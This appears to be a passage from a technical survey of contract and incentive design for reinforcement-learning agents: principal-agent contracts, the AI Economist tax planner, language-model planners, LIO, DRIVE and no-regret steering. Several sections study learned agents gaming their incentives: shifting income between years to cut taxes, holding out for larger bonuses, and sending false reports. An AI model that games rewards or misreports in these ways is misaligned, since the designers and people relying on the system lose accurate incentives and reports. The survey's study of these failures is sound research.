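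In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could propose that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 5 − 2 = 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. A lone cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection, whatever the other agent does. Both agents should accept the contract, since they expect 3 each with it and 1 each without it. When both cooperate, no money changes hands, whereas the outside principal had to pay 4 because it could only offer rewards and not fine a defector. The reward sharing behind the self-interest level also needs no outside money, but it moves reward all the time instead of only after a defection.

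Haupt and colleagues prove that if every agent can see the full state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, all subgame-perfect equilibria of the extended game maximise total welfare. The intuition is that an agent that can propose any contract can keep whatever the others don't need in order to accept, so it gains most when the total is largest. For the same reason, the outcome may be very unequal. In the dilemma, the proposer could demand cooperation and a fee of 1.9. The other agent would accept because it would get 1.1, compared with 1 if it refused, and the proposer would get 4.9.

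They also prove that a wider range of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. But in practice, a wider range gives the agents more to explore, and an agent can't tell what a contract is worth until everyone has learned how to behave under it. Haupt and colleagues address this with a training method adapted from multi-objective reinforcement learning, and test it in one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. In the 2023 version, the designer wrote the conditions for payment by hand and the agents chose only one number, such as the size of a fine. Ivanov and colleagues call these contracts effective against social dilemmas but object that they depend on the designer's knowledge of the game.

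The constant-share scheme in the Coin Game experiment is loosely based on this approach but is a poor test of it. The scheme has no hand-written conditions and lacks the fine that makes the contract in the prisoner's dilemma free. A different weakness of Haupt and colleagues' contracts is that someone has to enforce them.

### Small errors with large effects

The cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent between two actions, so a slight miscalculation can change which one it takes. Suppose work in the one-step example costs the agent 0.81 instead of 0.8. A payment of 1 is then too low, because the agent gets 0.09 by working and 0.1 by shirking. It shirks, and the principal's expected earnings fall from 0.5 to 0.06.

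Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the payments, which they call nudging. If the principal's estimate of each action's value to the agent could be wrong by up to 0.01, the principal should set payments so that it estimates working to be worth 0.02 more to the agent than not working. This raises the payment for a good outcome from 1 to 1.025 and reduces the principal's expected earnings by about 0.02. The margin is more expensive when outcomes depend less on effort. If working raised the chance of a good outcome only from 0.1 to 0.2, the same margin would add 0.2 to the payment.

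The Coin Game on a smaller, 3 × 3 grid needed such a margin. Without it, the new agents found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than the recommended ones, and welfare was no better than with a constant share. Ivanov and colleagues suspect the cause is their simplifying assumption that agents follow advice either always or never. Adding a payment worth 10% of welfare restored near-optimal results and raised the rate at which agents followed the advice from about 80% to 90%. Because the method at first failed on the smaller grid, the easier of the two games, its success on the larger one is not strong evidence that the payments will be right elsewhere.

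Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, give a repair with a general guarantee. If the agent can gain at most ε by ignoring the principal's advice, the principal replaces each payment p with

(1 − √ε) × p + √ε × r

where r is the principal's own reward for that outcome. The agent now gets a small share of the principal's reward, so when it is nearly indifferent it leans towards the action that is better for the principal. In the example, the agent gains 0.01 by shirking, so √ε is 0.1 and the payment for a good outcome becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 14/9 = 1.06. That is enough to make the agent work, and the principal earns 0.45. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the principal loses at most (H + 1)√ε. With ten steps and an ε of 0.0001, that is at most 0.11 out of a possible 10.

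### Agents that plan ahead

In the three-state example, the principal could carry out its threat because good and bad first outcomes led to different states. If both led to the same state, a contract that depends only on the current state would have to treat the agent the same way after either outcome, so the principal could not make the threat. A principal that remembers the first outcome still could.

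Bollini and colleagues prove that when the agent plans ahead and the principal can commit in advance, contracts that depend on history can earn the principal more than any that depend only on the state and the time step. History-dependent contracts are also easier to compute, since an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best ones, while finding the best contracts that ignore history is NP-hard, even approximately.

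To avoid storing the whole history, the algorithm reduces it to one number, a promise of how much the agent can still expect to earn. In the example, the promise is 0.1 after a good first outcome and 0 after a bad one. The algorithm works back from the last step, finding the principal's best contract for each state and each promise on a grid of values. The agent's expected payment minus its effort, plus the promise for the next step, must equal the current promise to within a small error. That error can give the agent a small incentive to ignore the advice, but the repair above removes this incentive.

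Ivanov and colleagues' use of state-only contracts is consistent with these results because the two groups solve different problems. Bollini and colleagues assume that the principal will carry out its threats. A principal that can't commit to its threats has no use for the additional memory in these tasks, and can use the alternating algorithm instead.

### Information that arrives halfway

A principal may get information before the final outcome, such as a progress report. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) compares two ways of using this information, paying for progress and stopping the project.

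In their first example, a teacher gives a student a programming task that is worth 5 to the teacher if it succeeds. Preparing for a mid-term presentation costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing, while a student who doesn't prepare always fails. The program is certain to succeed after a pass and has a 10% chance after a fail if the student does no further work. The best contract that pays only for the final result offers 2.22 for a success and earns the teacher 2.53 on average. Paying 2 for a pass and 0.1 for a success earns the teacher 2.66. Paying for the pass is cheaper because only a student who prepared can get that money, while an unprepared student may still finish the program by luck and be paid for it. By the same arithmetic, paying 2 for a pass and nothing for the program would earn the teacher 2.75, but the student would then be indifferent about preparing.

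In the second example, an employer earns 10 if a task succeeds. Effort at the start costs the worker 8 and almost always leads to a good interim review, after which success is certain. Without this effort, the review is bad, and the worker can then spend 4 for a 60% chance of success. The best ordinary contract pays 8 for success. Under this contract, the worker skips the early effort and tries to rescue the project later, and the employer earns 1.2. If the employer instead offers 8.2 and ends the project after a bad review, the worker makes the early effort and the employer earns 1.78.

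That contract has the same weakness as the threat to pay nothing. After a bad review, ending the project would earn the employer nothing, while offering the worker a payment of 8.2 to try to rescue it would earn the employer 1.08 on average. A worker who expects the employer to relent has no reason to make the early effort. Paying for progress requires only that the employer keep its promises, which a legal contract can usually enforce.

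Zhang and Fang also show that payments for progress help when the interim result reveals what the agent did, but not when it depends only on luck. Ending a project early can help in both cases, because it also stops projects that have gone badly by chance. Neither method helps if the final outcome already reveals the interim result.

### Agents with mistaken beliefs

The linear program assumes the agent and the principal agree on how likely each outcome is. If the agent in the one-step example believes work succeeds only 70% of the time, it needs a payment of 0.8/(0.7 − 0.1) = 1.33. The principal knows it will pay this 90% of the time, so it earns only 0.2. If the agent is overconfident and believes work always succeeds and shirking never does, it will work for 0.8. The principal then earns 0.68, more than if it could see the agent's action, and the agent expects to break even but loses 0.08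 on average.

*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the linear program to this case. The adapted program minimises the payments the principal expects to make, subject to constraints that use the agent's beliefs about what will happen. In small random problems with five states and three actions, principals promised more when beliefs differed than when both sides knew the truth, but they paid less and earned more. The agents expected more than they received, so the principals profited partly by exploiting the agents' mistakes. A principal that wants to maximise welfare would do better to correct such mistakes if it can.

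The principal also has to find out what the agent believes. In Yılmaz and colleagues' method, the principal starts with a list of about 300 possible beliefs. After each episode, it gives more weight to those that would explain the agent's actions, then picks one at random according to its weight and designs the next contract for an agent with that belief. With three steps per episode, the principal identified the agent's beliefs within 200 episodes. With one step, it sometimes settled on the wrong ones because it rarely saw the agent in certain states. When the right beliefs weren't on the list, the principal's estimates didn't settle, and even small errors in them could substantially reduce its payoff.

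The method requires the principal to know the agent's costs and to see its actions. But a principal that sees actions can often pay for them directly, so the agent's beliefs about outcomes matter much less. Yılmaz and colleagues leave the more important case, in which actions are hidden, for future work.

### Whom to recruit and who benefits

Sometimes the existing agents are unsuited to the task. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) lets the principal recruit agents as well as pay them. In its version of Cleanup, five agents harvest apples, and the principal can add up to five cleaners and pay them from a tax on the harvest. The contract must leave the harvesters at least as well off as before and the cleaners no worse off for joining.

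Testing one contract means training all the agents under it, so the principal can't try many. The search method, cPMES, fits a statistical model to the contracts tested so far, then tests the contract expected to reveal most about the trade-off between good results and meeting those conditions. After 20 tests, the best contract had five cleaners and a tax of 4%. Each harvester's return was 49.96, compared with 30.27 when the principal recruited nobody. The comparison doesn't show how much the payments contributed, because five extra agents in a game that needs cleaning might have helped under many contracts. The cleaners earned an average of 0.28, which met the condition that they not lose by joining, but almost all the benefit went to the harvesters.

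*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) makes equality part of the principal's objective. The agents play a Coin Game in which each agent's hidden skill level multiplies what it earns from a coin. The principal offers every agent the same percentage of what that agent collects and keeps the rest. It also learns much more slowly than the agents. Equality in the table is 1 minus the Gini index, so 1 means everyone has the same wealth. The figures in every row except the last include the principal's wealth.

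| Principal | Equality | Total wealth | Wealth of the poorest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises its own income | 0.200 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Offers a fixed percentage | 0.947 | 45.5 | 11.2 |
| Is penalised for unequal wealth | 0.992 | 45.5 | 14.7 |
| None | 0.952 | 44.6 | 18.0 |

The selfish principal took so much that the agents had little reason to collect coins, which left it poor too. Penalising differences in wealth fixed this. The penalty must include the principal's wealth, because otherwise a contract under which every agent earns nothing would count as perfectly fair. Rewarding the principal for the agents' total earnings worked less reliably. The total was 43.0 at one setting but fell to 21.2 when the weight on the agents' earnings was slightly higher.

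The improvement over a fixed percentage is modest. Total wealth is the same, and the main change is that the poorest party gets 14.7 instead of 11.2. The poorest agent was better off with no principal, because the total was then split two ways instead of three. In this game, the principal's contracts mostly prevented the harm that a selfish principal would have caused.

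## Setting taxes and bonuses for agents that learn

A contract works only if the agent responds to it as the principal calculated, and agents that are still learning often don't. They have to adapt again each time the principal changes a tax or bonus. The principal can't judge the change straight away, because the agents' first reaction may be nothing like the behaviour they settle into later.

The choice of method depends mainly on what the principal knows about how the agents learn. If it can simulate them, it can test many tax and bonus rules that way. If it knows the formula they use to update their policies, it can calculate how a slightly larger bonus would change the next update. If it knows only that their regret stays low, it can still steer them to some outcomes.

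### Training a tax planner together with its taxpayers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated government and its taxpayers at the same time. A longer *AI Economist* paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) gives the full method. Four or ten agents on a grid collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes labour, which lowers the agent's utility, and each extra coin adds less utility than the one before.

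An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the principal, which these papers call the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It later divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner sees incomes, inventories and market prices but not the agents' skills. In one version it maximises the product of productivity (total coins) and equality (1 if everyone has the same number of coins). In another it maximises the agents' average utility, giving poorer agents more weight.

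The problem has two levels. The agents maximise their own utility under the current taxes, while the planner looks for the taxes under which the agents' best behaviour gives the highest welfare. Both learn with PPO. If they simply start together, an untrained agent spends labour, earns little, pays tax on what it does earn, and may learn to do nothing. The researchers therefore stagger the training:

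1. The agents learn without taxes, and the labour costs rise gradually to their full level.
2. Taxes begin with a cap of 10%, which then rises. The planner's choices are close to random, so the agents learn how to respond to many different rates.
3. The planner becomes less random and starts to favour the rates that raise welfare, while the agents keep adapting.

Entropy regularisation controls the randomness. It adds a bonus to the planner's objective, proportional to

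entropy = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of choosing rate a. If the planner is equally likely to pick any of 21 rates, the entropy is log 21, or about 3.04. If it is certain to pick one, the entropy is 0. A large bonus keeps the taxes nearly random, and reducing it lets the planner settle. A smaller bonus of the same kind keeps the agents exploring.

### Checking the planner against a known answer

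For an economy in which everyone makes just one decision, how much to work, the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rate at each income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight the planner gives to an extra coin for people above that income, and a describes how incomes are spread around it. The elasticity, e, is how strongly people's income responds to the tax. If G is 0.4, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. If e is 1 instead, the rate falls to 23%.

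Zheng and colleagues tested the AI Economist in a one-step economy of 100 agents. The AI Economist's tax schedule closely matched the Saez schedule, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. So the method can find a known optimum, at least when agents don't trade or affect each other's work.

In the building economy, the agents do affect one another. When the second-highest tax rate rose, the two least skilled agents earned less, even though neither made enough to pay it, because the most skilled agent bought less wood and stone from them. The usual way of estimating elasticity misses such effects. It gave 0.87, but the Saez formula produced the highest welfare with an elasticity of about 3. In the example above, those two values would give tax rates of 26% and 9%.

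The 2020 paper reported a 16% improvement over the Saez schedule in the trade-off between equality and productivity. In the 2021 experiments, the improvement was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten, and average weighted utility rose by 8% and 2% respectively. In 2020 experiments with human participants earning real money, an AI-designed tax only roughly equalled the Saez schedule on the trade-off, but it did better on a welfare measure that favours the poor.

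### Tax gaming

The agents learned to shift income between years, which lowers their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins every year pays 80 over two years. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 40 + 10 = 50. If the two rates were swapped, it would pay 20 on steady earnings and 50 on bunched earnings.

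The AI Economist's schedule encouraged this behaviour because its highest rates fell on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates just above. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a version of the US federal schedule, in which rates rise with income. Even with the gaming, the learned taxes gave higher welfare. But a principal that wants to prevent tax avoidance for its own sake would have to include that in the objective, since the planner allowed it.

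All of this work also depends on the simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the need for accurate simulators among the main limits on such work, along with brittle results and sensitivity to settings. Zheng and colleagues say that their taxes are not ready for real-world use.

### Do the taxes need a neural network?

The AI Economist's planner is a network that sets tax rates based on the state of the economy. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced all of the network's inputs with ones, and performance didn't change, so fixed rates were apparently good enough in that economy.

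One approach uses a language model as the planner to search directly for fixed tax rates. Its prompt describes the problem and lists the taxes tried so far with their results. The model proposes the next tax, the agents train until they have adapted to it, and the result is added to the prompt. The planner doesn't need access to the agents' policies or learning rule.

The table compares two small language models with the AI Economist and with a simple rule that usually repeats the best option so far and occasionally tries another. Each cell gives the planner's payoff and, in brackets, the number of test steps before it settled. Harvest is the apple-picking game in which overpicked patches never recover. In the escape room, two of five agents must accept a small loss so that the others can leave, and the best possible payoff is 28.

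| Planner | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (36,000) | 35.6 (90,000) | 25.3 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (51,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 24.4 (34) |
| AI Economist | 44.7 (984,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 23.5 (5,050) |
| Simple trial and error | 44.0 (587,000) | 38.2 (2,003,000) | 24.0 (4,840) |

The language models settled far sooner and reached similar payoffs in two of the games. In Cleanup, the AI Economist did better because it set the bonus for cleaning at about 2.75, while Gemini stopped near 2. The language models tended to avoid extreme values and make small changes to their earlier answers. They also did worse when the prompt left out the description of the game, so part of their advantage came from prior knowledge. The step counts exclude the time the agents spend adapting to each new tax, but the researchers report the same overall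 pattern when they include it.

Simple trial and error roughly matched the AI Economist in two of the three games, so it would be sensible to try it before training a planner network.

### A whole economy of language models

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), the taxpayers are language models too. Each of the 100 workers has a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success, and a skill level drawn from US census data. The workers choose their hours, and the planner can change each tax bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points a year. In one version of the economy, workers also lose utility if they are dissatisfied with the tax they pay.

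In that version, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule, while a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez, but its results show the opposite. The search for the Saez schedule also started from the language model's solution, which makes the comparison slightly odd. The experiment supports the claim that a small language model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) can achieve most of a good tax schedule's welfare gain without training.

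The planner achieved higher welfare when it waited longer between tax changes. It reached 62% of the best known welfare with tax years of 8 steps, 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128, but doubling the year again brought no further gain. Workers took about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax, so a planner with short tax years was judging each schedule by behaviour left over from the previous one. Removing the planner's instruction to return to its best schedule reduced welfare from 85% to 63% of the best known level.

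Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. With three workers, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or fell with each new tax schedule.

### Calculating what a bonus will teach

If the principal knows how the agents update their policies, it doesn't have to test each bonus by trial and error. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for agents that reward one another. Its method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent an ordinary policy and a separate network that sets bonuses for the other agents' actions.

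An agent could instead treat giving a bonus as one more action and learn when to use it. However, the bonus reduces the giver's reward immediately, while the recipient changes its behaviour only after learning from the bonus, usually several episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by the rewards that follow within the same episode, so the giver learns from the lost reward but not from the later benefit.

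LIO calculates the delayed benefit. Let θ be the parameters of the recipient's policy and η those of the payer's bonus network. The recipient takes one policy-gradient step of size β on its return, bonuses included:

θ′ = θ + β ∇θ J_recipient(θ, η)

The payer wants the updated recipient to behave in a way that raises the payer's own return, minus α times the bonuses it paid. The chain rule gives the effect of a change in η:

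change = (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ × ∂J_payer/∂θ′ − α × ∂(bonuses)/∂η

The term ∂θ′/∂η measures how the bonus alters the recipient's update. For a policy-gradient learner, it is

∂θ′/∂η = β Σ ∇θ log π(aₜ) × (∂Gₜ/∂η)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode, aₜ is the recipient's action at step t, and Gₜ is its return from then on. The payer estimates the remaining term, ∂J_payer/∂θ′, from a new episode played after the recipient's update. It therefore judges each bonus by the behaviour that followed it. LOLA, an opponent-shaping method, uses a related gradient but influences others through the agent's ordinary actions.

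In the standard prisoner's dilemma, suppose the payer cooperates half the time and offers a bonus η for cooperation. The recipient cooperates with probability θ. Cooperating loses it 2 if the payer cooperates and 1 if the payer defects, or 1.5 on average, so its update is θ′ = θ + β(η − 1.5). It becomes more cooperative only if the bonus exceeds 1.5. The payer gains 3 from the recipient's cooperation when it cooperates itself and 4 when it defects, an average of 3.5. Raising the bonus by a small amount therefore changes the payer's objective at the rate

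3.5β − αθ

If β is 0.1, θ is 0.5 and α is 1, this is 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, so the payer cuts the bonus. If α is 0.1 instead, it is +0.3 and the payer raises the bonus. The payer is wrong to cut the bonus in the first case, because it counts the benefit of only one update even though the recipient would go on cooperating afterwards. Yang and colleagues list this among the method's open problems, noting that the cost of a bonus can drive it to zero before its effect on learning is measurable.

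### What LIO agents did

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They do not prove this for general Markov games, where every change to a bonus also changes the game's equilibria.

In the escape room with two agents, one has to pull a lever at a loss of 1 before the other can leave and collect 10. LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, and to the best possible total of 8 in a version with three agents. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals. Learners that could give bonuses as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other ate nearly all the apples and gave it bonuses for cleaning. Their total reward approached what a single controller achieved when it ran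 both agents.

A test with scripted partners exposed a flaw in the bonus network for Cleanup. Midway through training, the network gave a much larger bonus for cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses as well. The researchers suggest that the real partner had stopped missing by then, so the training data no longer included examples of the difference. Keeping some random exploration would help, but the agents would then sometimes stop cooperating at random.

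LIO agents serve their own interests, and a principal can't rely on them to serve the group's. When one played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected itself. Their combined reward was higher than under mutual defection but lower than under mutual cooperation.

The basic method requires each agent's policy parameters and gradients. In a decentralised version, each agent estimates the others' policies from their observed actions and uses those estimates to calculate their updates. This version also solved the escape room, but more slowly. Each agent still has to know the others' observations and rewards, and that they learn by policy gradients.

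### One designer for all the agents

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) moved the bonus network from the agents to a principal in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. The agents are ordinary learners, and the principal adjusts its taxes or bonuses to raise social welfare. It computes its gradient with the same chain rule as LIO, summed over all the agents. A gradient taken through another learner's learning step is called a meta-gradient, and a problem in which one optimisation contains another is called bilevel.

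In an escape room where two of the five agents had to pull the lever, this designer reached the best possible result, about 26. Three agents collected 10 each, two lost 1 each, and the two bonuses of just over 1 each were subtracted from the total. The designer also reached the optimum, about 40, in a ten-agent version. A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in the style of the AI Economist, succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good settings.

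The gap was smaller in the building economy because agents there earn something under almost any tax, so an ordinary planner always has results to learn from. In the escape room, a bonus of 0.9 has no more effect than no bonus, and an ordinary planner learns nothing until the bonus it offers happens to exceed 1 for long enough.

In one run with agents that had first trained without taxes, the meta-gradient designer was taxing the skilled agents so heavily at 1,300 episodes that everyone ended up with nearly the same income. The equality score rose sharply, and so did measured welfare, because the agents had not yet responded. The agents then stopped earning, and activity reached its lowest point at around 8,900 episodes. The designer later repaired the damage by lowering taxes, but a real government might not get that chance. A principal that looks only one update ahead should check every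 apparent success again after the agents have had time to adapt.

Gasztowtt and colleagues could not reproduce the designer's success. It failed to converge in their three games, with average payoffs of 16.5 in Harvest, 16.4 in Cleanup and 2.5 in the escape room. The test put the designer at a disadvantage, though, because its agents adapted for only one episode after each change, while the other planners' agents trained for longer. They set this limit because following the gradient through many updates takes a lot of memory. In the original escape room, they also replaced the designer's network with bonuses learned directly as numbers, with no loss of performance.

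### When the size of the rewards changes

A bonus that is large enough now can become too small when payoffs change. If every payoff in the standard prisoner's dilemma becomes ten times as large, the conflict stays the same, but the fine needed to prevent defection rises from just over 2 to just over 20. LIO has this weakness because its designer sets a maximum bonus in advance and its network needs time to relearn.

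Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose DRIVE, a method that needs no fixed incentive amounts. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus the reported reward, and both adjust the rewards they learn from by this difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector that regularly exploits its partner reports 5. The partner, which has been getting 0, replies with −5. The defector then learns from a reward of 0 and the partner from a reward of 5. Cooperating is now better whether the other agent cooperates (3 rather than 0) or defects (5 rather than 1). If all payoffs grow tenfold, the differences also grow tenfold.

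In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and a 12-agent harvest game, DRIVE kept the agents cooperating while the researchers scaled the rewards up, down or in waves. Cooperation dipped briefly when the waves brought all rewards close to zero. LIO continued to perform well in a four-player Coin Game but got significantly worse elsewhere. With constant rewards, an older method that exchanges fixed tokens did about as well as DRIVE.

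DRIVE depends on honest reports. If both agents cooperate and earn 3, the correct reply is 0. An agent that replies −5 makes its partner learn from a reward of −2, as though cooperating had been a mistake. Like D3C, the method therefore suits a principal that can install the learning rule in every agent. The proof that scaling rewards does no harm also assumes that all agents' rewards change by the same factor at the same time.

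### Fines that agents impose on each other

A further problem with punishment is that it usually lowers the punisher's own reward too, so each agent would rather leave it to someone else. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a fixed rule for when to punish. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It treats an action as defection if the network assigns that action more than an equal share of the probability, and it punishes the worst actions hardest. It also punishes less often if punishment isn't working. For example, after four periods, three of which brought no improvement, it punishes a defection with probability 1/4.

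The necessary fine is easy to calculate in a public goods game. Five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a pot, which the game triples and shares equally. A contributor gets back 3/5 of its contribution, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a defector δ, contributing is better when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In the experiments, the learners needed a larger fine. A fine of 0.2 worked only when punishers lost little of their own reward by punishing, and 0.3 worked at every level of loss tested.

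The method got agents in the Coin Game to leave each other's coins alone, with a total reward of 24.6. Without the network that detects defection, the total was 0.01. Removing the rule that makes agents punish less often barely changed the total reward in any of the four games, but the totals don't include what the agents spent on punishment, which the rule should reduce.

A principal should define defection carefully, because an agent punishes whatever harms it. In a market, that could mean punishing a rival for lowering its prices, even though customers, and a regulator acting for them, would want the lower prices.

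### Steering agents that have low regret

All these methods assume a simulator, a known update rule or agents that run a prescribed program. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) assume only that each agent's average regret falls toward zero. The principal knows the game and a bound on the regret. It watches the agents play for T rounds and can pay them but not fine them. It wants them to play a chosen equilibrium almost all the time while the average payment per round falls toward zero. Zhang and colleagues call this the steering problem.

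In one version of the stag hunt, two agents get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents are hunting hare, and the principal wants them to hunt stag.

A fixed total budget can't guarantee this. While its partner hunts hare, an agent needs a payment of more than 1 to switch to stag. The agents could both hunt hare whenever that is an equilibrium under the offered payments. If the principal offers enough to break the equilibrium, one agent hunts stag alone and collects more than 1, and both hunt hare again once that is an equilibrium. With a budget of 100, the principal can afford fewer than 100 such rounds. Over a million rounds, the average regret from those rounds is negligible, so the agents satisfy the assumption and still hunt hare almost always.

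Many real learners are easier to influence than this, as in the earlier example of a temporary bonus. The argument shows only that low regret alone doesn't guarantee such a result.

If the total may grow, the following rule works. The principal pays a stag hunter a small amount α every time, plus 1 if its partner hunts hare:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4 + α | 0 + 1 + α |
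| **Agent hunts hare** | 3 | 1 |

Hunting stag is now better than hunting hare by at least α in every round, so each round of hunting hare adds at least α to an agent's regret. The share of rounds an agent spends hunting hare is therefore at most its average regret divided by α. The payment of 1, like the promise to a lone cooperator in k-implementation, costs the principal nothing once both agents hunt stag.

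A larger α gets the agents to switch sooner but costs more in every round. Setting it to the square root of the average regret balances the two. If each agent's total regret is √T, the limits per agent are:

| Rounds | α | Share of rounds hunting hare | Average payment | Total payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2 million |

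The average payment per round falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, while the total keeps rising. To cut the average payment by a factor of ten, the principal needs 10,000 times as many rounds. That is tolerable for bidding programs that interact thousands of times a second but not for a yearly tax. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual learners may be much faster.

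The payments can be low only because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, so the principal would have to pay each agent at least 2 a round forever. Before choosing a payment scheme, it therefore helps to know whether the good outcome is already an equilibrium.

### Steering in longer games

In games with several moves, the principal may see only what the agents did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues prove that payments with a fixed upper limit can then fail. In their example, many hunters move one after another in random order, and the hunt ends as soon as someone chooses hare. While the others all choose hare, a hunter's choice of stag matters only if that hunter moves first. With 20 hunters, each moves first in about one hunt in 20, so the bonus for choosing stag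 would have to be more than 10, in a game where no hunter can otherwise earn more than 1.

Steering becomes possible again if the largest single payment may grow with the number of rounds, T, but the average payment then falls only as T^(−1/8). Some equilibria require the principal to give advice as well as money. For example, if the best equilibrium has agents choosing at random, payments alone may not lead them to it. In simpler games, the principal can also work out the best equilibrium while steering, at a somewhat slower rate.

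### Agents that mislead a learning principal

A principal that doesn't know the agents' payoffs can work in two phases. It first varies its payments to find out how much is needed, then keeps paying that amount. This is reasonable with simple learners, but it gives a cleverer agent a reason to act as if it needs a larger payment.

Suppose an agent loses 2 units of reward a round by cooperating. The principal starts with no bonus and raises it by 0.5 after every 100 rounds without cooperation. Once the agent cooperates, the bonus stays fixed. A simple learner starts cooperating when the bonus reaches 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5 a round. An agent that holds out until the bonus reaches 4 gains 2 a round. It forgoes 150 units by waiting 300 more rounds, but recovers them in the next 100 rounds because it gains 1.5 more a round than the simple learner.

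An agent can hold out for a higher bonus and still have low regret. Regret compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by always taking the same action under the same offers. If the agent had cooperated from the start, it would have lost 500 while the bonus was 2 or less and gained only 300 while the bonus rose from 2.5 to 3.5, so holding out leaves it with no regret. This comparison doesn't account for the agent's influence on the offers, which rose because it refused the earlier ones.

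Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back if they expect good results to bring higher targets. The usual remedies limit how much an agent's behaviour can affect its own terms. With several similar agents, the principal can base each one's bonus on what the others accept, on the same principle as a second-price auction. This fails if the agents hold out together for larger bonuses. The principal can also announce a maximum bonus in advance, but this works only if it would really refuse to pay more.

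Agents can manipulate taxes that respond to their behavior in the same way. If next year's rates depend on this year's incomes, an agent may earn less now to get a lower rate later. In the building economy, fixed rates did as well as responsive ones, so the principal could prevent this by fixing the rates, with no apparent loss.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the principal needs | Main expense | Typical failure |
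| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training of planner and agents | A realistic simulator | Very long training; about a billion steps for the AI Economist | The rule suits the simulator and not the real agents |
| Language model or simple search over fixed rates | The result of each rule it tries | Time for the agents to adapt to each rule | The search stops near its early guesses |
| Gradients through the agents' updates | The agents' update rule and their policies, or good estimates of them | Memory and computation for each update | The designer chases short-term gains or drops a bonus too early |
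| Rewards and fines between agents | Agents that follow the scheme and report honestly | Payments, and losses to agents that punish | False reports, or fines of the wrong size |
| Steering | The game's payoffs and a limit on regret | Payments whose total keeps growing | Very slow progress |

A principal with a simulator should start with fixed rates and a simple search, giving the agents plenty of time to adapt before scoring each set of rates. Gradients are worth the extra effort when small bonuses have no visible effect, as in the escape room, and the principal can see how the agents learn. Steering suits a principal that faces other people's agents, knows their payoffs, and wants an outcome they would keep to on their own.

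## Learners that shape each other's learning

Taxes, bonuses and steering all require a principal that can pay or charge the agents. A principal that controls only one agent, such as the owner of one trading program, has to rely on how that agent's behaviour affects what the other agents learn. Researchers call the deliberate use of this effect opponent shaping, even when the other agents are potential partners.

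### Why plain learners defect

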